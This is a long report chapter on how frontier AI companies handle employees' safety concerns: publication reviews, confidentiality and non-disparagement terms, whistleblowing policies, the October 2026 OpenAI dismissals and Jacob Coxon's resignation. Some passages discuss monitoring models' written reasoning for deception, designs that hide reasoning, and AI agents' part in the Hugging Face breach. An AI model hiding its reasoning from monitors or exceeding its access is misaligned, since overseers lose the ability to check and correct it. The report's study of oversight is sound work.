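Companies usually review their researchers' papers before publication. Reviewers can catch trade secrets, private data, inventions the company hasn't yet patented, or instructions that would help someone misuse a model. They can also stop a paper because its findings are bad for business, and outsiders may never learn it existed.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. They and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. It discussed the energy used in training, the prejudices models absorb from internet text, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine. Gebru had a manager's approval to submit the paper to a conference, but in November more senior managers told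 her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees.

Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's record on diversity. On 2 December Google ended her employment immediately, saying it was accepting her resignation and that the email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says Google fired her.

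Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks. He also said the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work on making models more efficient and less biased. These are ordinary academic objections, but the authors could have answered them by adding references, and the conference had its own reviewers to judge the paper's quality. Other Google researchers said that internal reviewers normally looked for confidential material and often approved papers at short notice. If so, Google applied a stricter standard to a paper that criticised its technology. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, says the case contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit.

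Later that December, Reuters reported that Google had added a separate review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as facial analysis, bias in Google's own services, or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. Legal advice is sensible for research that sorts people by race, but a public relations team has no special ability to tell whether a finding is true. In at least three cases, according to Reuters, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One manager said a paper on recommendation systems should "strike a positive tone" but shouldn't hide the real challenges. Reuters couldn't establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

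Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. She had reportedly used an automated program to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she was trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal. A company has good reason to punish someone who removes colleagues' private data, but a rule against copying documents especially affects people who need evidence for a complaint.

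Google faced a similar dispute in 2022, when it dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher who had challenged its published claims about using AI to design chips. Google said that his criticism didn't meet its standards for publication and that it had dismissed him for cause. He sued for wrongful termination, and according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, Google tried to have such a case thrown out before settling. The settlement didn't resolve the scientific argument or the reason for the dismissal.

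By 2025 commercial secrecy had become a more prominent reason for restricting papers. Current and former researchers told the *Financial Times* that April that Google DeepMind had made publication harder and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said the company had blocked research showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, as well as a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, which it feared would look hostile to OpenAI. Google DeepMind said its changes preserved researchers' ability to publish, and a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security vulnerabilities. A six-month delay is a reasonable way to protect a new technique, but withholding a safety comparison between products is much harder to justify, because customers need that information while the products are on sale.

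*Wired* reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people familiar with the team thought the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. OpenAI said that its economists did rigorous work and that it had widened the team's scope. Kwon's argument is a fair reason to fund retraining for workers, but not to publish less about how many need it. The claim that OpenAI became reluctant to publish is hard to check because it concerns a change in attitude more than any particular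 paper.

To guard against the kind of selective publication that Oostrom found in drug trials, a developer could publish how many papers its reviewers stopped or delayed, with a general reason for each. This would reveal no trade secrets, and a researcher who disagreed with the reason given could at least dispute it inside the company.

### Confidentiality agreements

Staff at frontier developers generally sign confidentiality agreements. These protect model designs and customers' data, but they also cover most of the evidence an employee would need to support a public warning, such as test results and internal messages. An employee can say that a model is worrying without breaking the agreement, but the public has little reason to believe the warning without evidence.

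Broadly worded contracts can even deter employees from taking concerns to the government. In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said that the agreements could have led to penalties for staff who took concerns to federal regulators, and that they required staff to give up the rewards federal law offers whistleblowers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent disclosures to regulators. Even if OpenAI never meant to use the contracts that way, an employee reading one without a lawyer could easily have decided to say nothing.

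### Non-disparagement clauses and earned shares

A non-disparagement clause bars the person who signs it from criticising the company, even using public information. It can be fair in a settlement where a company and a departing employee agree to stop attacking each other. It does not protect trade secrets, which a confidentiality agreement already covers. A former safety researcher who has signed one could breach it just by publicly agreeing with a critical newspaper article.

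In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that they had agreed to this. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned the right to keep. Staff at AI companies receive much of their pay as equity, which vests over several years.

OpenAI could also bar former employees from the sales at which they could turn their equity into cash. Because its shares weren't traded on a stock market, someone excluded from those sales might be unable to sell valuable equity. The company could therefore put pressure on former employees without taking back their shares.

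Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described Microsoft's unapproved test in India, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, which was most of his family's wealth. He kept it because the company changed its policy after the arrangement became public.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. *Vox* then published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. He may have signed them without noticing those passages, but as chief executive he was still responsible for the terms. Later that May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement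 clauses, except where the clauses bound both sides.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, credited the company for this change but warned that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. US senators also asked about the company's employment practices that summer in *Letter to OpenAI* (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

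Other companies besides OpenAI have used such clauses. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and that some of these agreements had left people unsure whether they could mention the terms. It said it was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. Meta, by contrast, used an arbitration clause in the contract of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, to stop her promoting a critical memoir she had published. Transformer reports that when she appeared on stage in London in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook. The book was already on sale, so the restriction mainly prevented her from answering questions about it.

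### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Hilton were among them, and six signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and that employees are among the few people able to hold the companies to account. The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints in full, asks companies to accept four principles:

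1. A company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide an anonymous way, one that employees can verify, to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
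4. It won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most contentious. It would protect an employee who deliberately broke a confidentiality agreement from being dismissed, demoted or otherwise harmed for the disclosure. A company could reasonably worry that an employee who lost an internal argument would decide that the process had "failed" and publish the company's secrets. The signatories tried to limit this by saying that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. They did not say who would decide whether the process was adequate. An independent organisation of the kind mentioned in the second principle could decide, but only if the company allowed employees to show it the evidence.

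OpenAI has since adopted much of the first principle by agreeing not to take back vested equity. It has also set up an anonymous channel for concerns, but what is reported there goes to the company's own staff. The signatories wanted a channel that also reached people outside the company.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's shared document

Rules on contact with outsiders protect secrets that could be worth billions of dollars to a rival. They can also isolate safety researchers, who often need colleagues at other organisations to check their work. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

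In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said that he had removed sensitive material from the document, that asking outsiders for feedback was normal at OpenAI, and that the company objected to a line about its planning for very advanced AI within a few years. He had earlier written a memo calling OpenAI's security inadequate against foreign spies and shared it with board members. He said that he received a warning for this and that the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI later said that his security concerns were not the cause.

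Aschenbrenner had also declined to sign the employees' letter demanding that the board resign after it dismissed Altman. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz thought Aschenbrenner's account looked bad for OpenAI if it was true and complete, but warned that it was only one side of the story. An employer may not want to publish its evidence against a former employee, but without that evidence outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have treated the document as a leak if someone less critical had shared it.

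### The dismissals of October 2026

Two and a half years later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute that also involved outside researchers. Behind the dispute was a technical argument about whether people would still be able to follow how AI models reason. Many models write out their reasoning in text before they answer, which lets people look for signs of deception. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

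By the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, then shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. This account comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

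At the same time, OpenAI was letting METR investigate the Hugging Face breach, with Korbak as the technical contact. Greenblatt was helping METR read the agents' records. Korbak says he raised concerns inside OpenAI that METR wouldn't get enough access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

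On 1 September the technology news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but also said he was worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. About a week later, on 1 October according to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

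Greenblatt denies giving *The Information* any confidential information. The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI gave each researcher a different explanation and, according to the researchers, put none of the explanations in writing. Korbak says OpenAI cited the way he had communicated with METR but didn't specify what he had said or when. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets. Both gave these accounts on X, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report republished by KJZZ.

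Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and says she asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately and told nobody what it contained. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang had done wrong.

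On 8 October the three dismissed researchers posted a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

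OpenAI has since told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the *Journal* that it hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but that using the app wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and didn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

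Public accounts up to late October indicate that OpenAI had not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or whether it had identified the source of the leak. Some evidence supports the company. A leak had apparently occurred, and the investigators also questioned other employees. Disappearing messages also prevent an employer from checking what its staff shared, and a company facing lawsuits may be legally required to keep staff communications. Korbak replies that such messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They protect a conversation if someone steals a phone, but here they may also have deleted the best evidence that he had done nothing wrong.

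OpenAI's explanations are vague and don't fit together well, particularly in Wang's case, which counts against the company. All three had also pressed it on safety. Korbak and Balesni did so partly by working with outsiders, and Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow down AI development. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, who runs AIWI, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah point out that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang two days after signing an accord that commits it to independent evaluation. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. That would be damning if METR was allowed to see the information, but OpenAI says the misconduct went further.

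Nobody can tell from the public record whether OpenAI retaliated. Someone independent of its managers could read the investigators' file and report whether it supports the dismissals, without publishing any secrets. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would be an obvious choice if it had the staff.

The dismissals may discourage other employees whatever the reason for them. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the dispute. But such fear would be natural if colleagues know that OpenAI dismissed the contact for an outside investigation and don't know which rule he broke. Employees at least know the limits that OpenAI set in November on Apollo's contact with staff, but those limits wouldn't reassure someone who wanted to speak privately.

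### Published whistleblowing policies

An internal reporting channel lets employees raise a problem without exposing trade secrets, and lets the company fix it quickly. It can also keep outsiders from learning about the problem and reveal to managers who their critics are. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and Anthropic published its own in December 2025. By January 2026 xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

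In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page version. Under the new *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Staff can report anonymously, and they can go to government bodies without telling the company. AIWI, which had reviewed the earlier policy, found that the new one significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. It considers the new policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier developer. However, it notes that the policy does not explain how to appeal, though OpenAI may have a procedure in practice. AIWI also finds it unclear how independent the compliance team is from the company's executives and lawyers.

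The policy treats misconduct and other safety concerns differently, which matters for disputes like the one in October. OpenAI formally investigates alleged misconduct, including intentional violations of its safety policies. For other safety concerns, its compliance team checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information. An employee who thinks the company has misjudged a model could learn only that the right people made the judgement with enough information. OpenAI may pass a concern to the Safety and Security Committee, but the employee has no guaranteed way to take it there.

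OpenAI's examples of misconduct also include using unapproved communication channels and making unauthorised disclosures to third parties. The outside authorities that staff may freely report to are regulators, law enforcement, legislators and other government bodies. The policy doesn't mention METR or any other private evaluator, so an employee who takes a concern to one has to rely on whatever separate permission the company has given.

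Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It leaves other misconduct to policies that the company hadn't published. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern him. Both are co-founders, so a report about a decision the founders had made together would still go to one of them. But Anthropic has promised to monitor how well the system works and to have people inside and outside the company review it, which AIWI says no other frontier developer had done publicly.

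xAI describes its protections in its safety framework. It promises that employees can report breaches anonymously without retaliation, and that they can go to government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75 per cent for its speak-up culture, while noting that it offered few details. The word "imminent" could exclude an employee who thinks that careless testing will cause an accident in two years' time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a fuller policy but kept it private.

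The table shows what each company had published by January 2026.

| Company | What it had published | Who receives reports inside the company | Reports to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy covering misconduct and AI safety | Compliance team; managers, lawyers and security staff can also take misconduct reports | Any government body, without notice to OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework only | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it protects them |
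| xAI | Short promises in its safety framework | Not specified | Government agencies, for imminent threats to public safety |
| Google DeepMind | No full policy | Not public | Not public |
| Meta | No full policy | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI and Anthropic attract most of the detailed complaints because their policies are published and so are easier to criticise. Google and Meta may have good systems that outsiders can't see, but they didn't answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. An AI company that AIWI wouldn't name sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their policies. AIWI cites a Dutch comparison of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems, in which Google ranked among the bottom three.

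None of these companies regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happened to the people who made them. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch firms, just over half published such statistics. A high number of reports isn't necessarily a bad sign. In a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Better-run companies may encourage more reports, so the study doesn't prove that reporting prevents lawsuits or fines, but it gives managers a reason not to assume that few reports means few problems.

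### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and found that many didn't know about or didn't understand their company's whistleblowing system. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* says that the majority didn't know whether their company had a policy. About half of those surveyed doubted their own ability to tell whether something they had seen was serious. The published accounts don't give the number surveyed, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may trust their employers less than their colleagues do. Some of this research predates the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish.

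Individual answers suggest why a policy might go unused. One insider felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using them. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage people from learning about the system before deciding whether to use it.

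AIWI has started a larger anonymous survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division, and covers what they worry about and what stops them from speaking. Every question is optional, including the one about where a person works. This protects respondents but makes it harder to confirm that they are employees, so AIWI plans to include questions that only insiders could answer.

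People who advise whistleblowers often warn against relying on internal channels. AIWI cites a figure that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases recorded by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. About three quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had also first reported internally. Because most whistleblowers start inside their companies, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, even if internal reporting adds little to the danger. The figures do show that people who use an internal channel can still face retaliation.

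### Trade secrets and clear rules for talking to evaluators

AI companies do have secrets that others want to steal. Weeks before the October dismissals became public, police arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to the Free Press Journal. A new model design can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and sometimes a single sentence can reveal the idea. If staff could share anything they considered relevant to safety, some would reveal secrets by mistake, and a few might use safety as an excuse to reveal them.

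Vague rules protect secrets poorly because cautious employees stop talking about everything and careless ones guess what they may say. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends telling employees explicitly what they should share with outside reviewers and interviewing them privately, with anonymity they can trust. It also warns that staff may hold back because a critical review could delay a launch or reduce the company's value, which would cost them money too. Clear permission to speak would remove the fear of breaking a rule by accident, but staff would still have that motive to hold back.

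Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, staff know that they may share anything outside a few excluded categories, so an engineer can answer a question about a failed test without wondering whether it is allowed. OpenAI approves which employees may share information with Apollo, as well as what they may share. This offers more protection against leaks, but the employee who knows about a problem may not be one of those approved.

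A company also needs to decide which messaging systems staff may use and who can read the messages. If all conversations are on OpenAI's Slack, managers may be able to find out who criticised them. Using Signal with disappearing messages would leave no messages to check when investigating a leak. An evaluator could instead keep the messages on its own system, where an independent investigator could open them if there were evidence that somebody had disclosed a secret.

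Employees who are unsure what they may say should be able to get a quick answer in writing. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt. If that permission was given in writing, the document could settle much of the argument about whether he exceeded it. A company could also promise to respond to honest mistakes with a warning or more training, and to give written reasons before dismissing anyone over contact with an evaluator.

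No rule can completely separate safety information from trade secrets, because a model's design may be both. According to The Hans India, the leak that OpenAI was investigating concerned "opaque recurrence", a feature of Astra that could make it harder to monitor how the model processes requests. Outsiders need to know whether a model's reasoning is harder to read than its predecessors', but a competitor could learn from the answer that the method works. OpenAI could let a few evaluators measure how much of the model's reasoning people can still read and publish whether monitoring still works, while keeping the technique confidential.

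## Resignations and disclosures: what people did and what followed

Employees who think a frontier developer is taking too much risk can keep arguing inside the company, complain to someone outside it, or leave. Most who have made their concerns public did so after resigning, when their employer could no longer fire them. Others lost their jobs during the dispute, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google, Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, and three more OpenAI researchers in October 2026.

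### Departures from Google and OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models, left Google in the spring of 2023. He told *The New York Times* that competition between the technology companies might be impossible to stop, and that part of him regretted his life's work. When the article seemed to suggest that he had left to criticise Google, he replied that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which in his view had "acted very responsibly". Google said it remained committed to a responsible approach.

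Hinton accused nobody of misconduct, but his explanation clearly describes a conflict of interest. He was one of the most respected scientists in the field, and he had felt obliged to consider his employer's interests when he spoke about the dangers of AI.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. The team studied how to control AI much more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but *Fortune*'s sources said the team never received it, which supports Leike's account.

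Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company disbanded the team. A commentary in Lawfare called the disbanding very bad news even for readers who doubt that AI could threaten humanity, because OpenAI had repeatedly said that it could.

Sutskever left in the same week. He wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and he gave no warning. A month later he founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) still lists him among the insiders who sounded the alarm. A safety researcher's departure is weak evidence of what that person thinks of the company.

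Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after six years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He wanted to publish more freely and to be less biased. He wrote that people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of financial conflicts of interest. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and it split up his team. Brundage later founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

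Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after working on safety there for four years. He said nothing publicly until January, when he called the race towards AGI a very risky gamble, according to Fortune (2025). He criticised the industry more than OpenAI, saying that no developer had solved the problem of keeping such systems under control, and that even a company that wanted to be careful would face pressure from rivals that cut corners.

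### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse. On 9 February 2026 he posted his resignation letter, in which he warned that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. He planned to study poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he had not been in charge of its safeguards as a whole.

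Sharma's letter attracted a lot of attention even though it reported no event, so nobody outside Anthropic could act on it. He may have had confidentiality obligations, or he may simply have wanted a different life.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned the same week over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in an essay for *The New York Times*. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that she had "deep reservations" about the strategy and saw a potential for manipulating users. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, and that information would be very valuable to an advertiser.

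OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements, to keep conversations private from advertisers and not to let advertising affect the model's answers. Hitzig expected the first version to follow these rules, but she worried that a company that depended on advertising would have strong incentives to override them later. She didn't think OpenAI had to choose between charging everyone and selling their attention. In a passage quoted in Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*, she asked whether companies could "design structures" that avoid both excluding people and manipulating them. She suggested using income from business customers to subsidise free access, and giving independent bodies real control over users' data.

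OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Outsiders can test Hitzig's prediction because OpenAI's advertising rules are public and can be compared with any later version.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

A thread that Jacob Coxon posted on 8 September 2026 had a far greater effect than any of these statements. He was 27, had studied mathematics at Cambridge, and was not a safety specialist. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. According to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, he joined OpenAI in 2023, was a core contributor to GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in July 2026.

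He chose Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his first interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. He found its efforts sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly develop AI more capable than people unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

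In the thread, Coxon announced his resignation and wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said they were racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building the technology sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

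Coxon gave different explanations for the two companies' behaviour, according to *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ that translates the thread at length. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger to heart. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble that no private company should be making.

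He was fairly hopeful that American developers could reach an agreement, and thought the Hugging Face breach had made one more realistic. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he asked other researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions".

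Supporters and critics called Coxon a whistleblower. He rejects the word because he revealed no company secrets and, as he sees it, only repeated in public what researchers say to one another, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. His thread described no failed test, broken rule or suppressed result. That kept him within his confidentiality obligations but left outsiders with few facts to check.

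Two of Coxon's colleagues immediately confirmed his claim about what they and others at Anthropic believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also said that current models pose relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that concern tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies.

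Two colleagues are too few to represent the company's staff, and people who choose to work on alignment probably worry more than other employees. Still, both men were speaking against their employer's interest, since admitting that the company has no plan makes it look bad.

Coxon's judgement of Anthropic's conduct rests on less experience. He had worked there for at most a little over two months, compared with about three years at OpenAI. His forecast that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 is even weaker as inside evidence. He knew how quickly unreleased models were improving, but nobody inside or outside a company has any experience of AI that improves itself.

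### How executives and lawmakers responded

The thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours and more than 100 million within days. Anthropic's first substantial response came on 10 September. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a spokesperson said the company would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and was interested in working with the rest of the industry on the pace of new releases. Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. On 12 September he published his essay calling for slower development, which other company leaders soon endorsed.

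Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned the forecasts and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Huang has a conflict of interest too, because Nvidia sells most of the chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. President Trump said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

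The reaction in Congress crossed party lines. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, said he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, cited polling in favour of a pause. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of the House on AI, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. However, most of those calling for new rules were Democrats.

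Some supporters of faster development saw a coordinated campaign for global regulation that would favour the largest companies. Nonprofits that have long warned of catastrophe promoted the thread, and some of their funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money and prioritises AI risk. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice afterwards. Both accounts could be true, since people can organise to spread a message that its author wrote sincerely. Organised promotion helps explain why news of this resignation spread so much more widely than news of Adler's.

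Coxon's proposals were milder than his accusations. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on 13 September, he said he would let the leading developers regulate themselves while Congress worked on a longer-term framework, because he thought their leaders genuinely wanted to slow down. He had just accused the same companies of gambling with people's lives. The two positions are easier to reconcile if he thinks competition, rather than bad faith, makes the companies reckless, which is close to what he had written about Anthropic.

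### The New York hearing

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that the companies were being "extremely reckless", according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. He thought a "kill switch" for rogue systems, one of the council's proposals, might help in the short term. In the longer term he wanted the development of frontier models to slow down.

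OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against xAI, which hadn't complied with her requests, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of those levels was remotely acceptable. The figure surely does matter, because if OpenAI regards even 1 per cent as unacceptable, it needs some way of telling whether the risk is above or below that. Hubinger's personal estimate for the industry is at least ten times higher.

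### What Coxon changed

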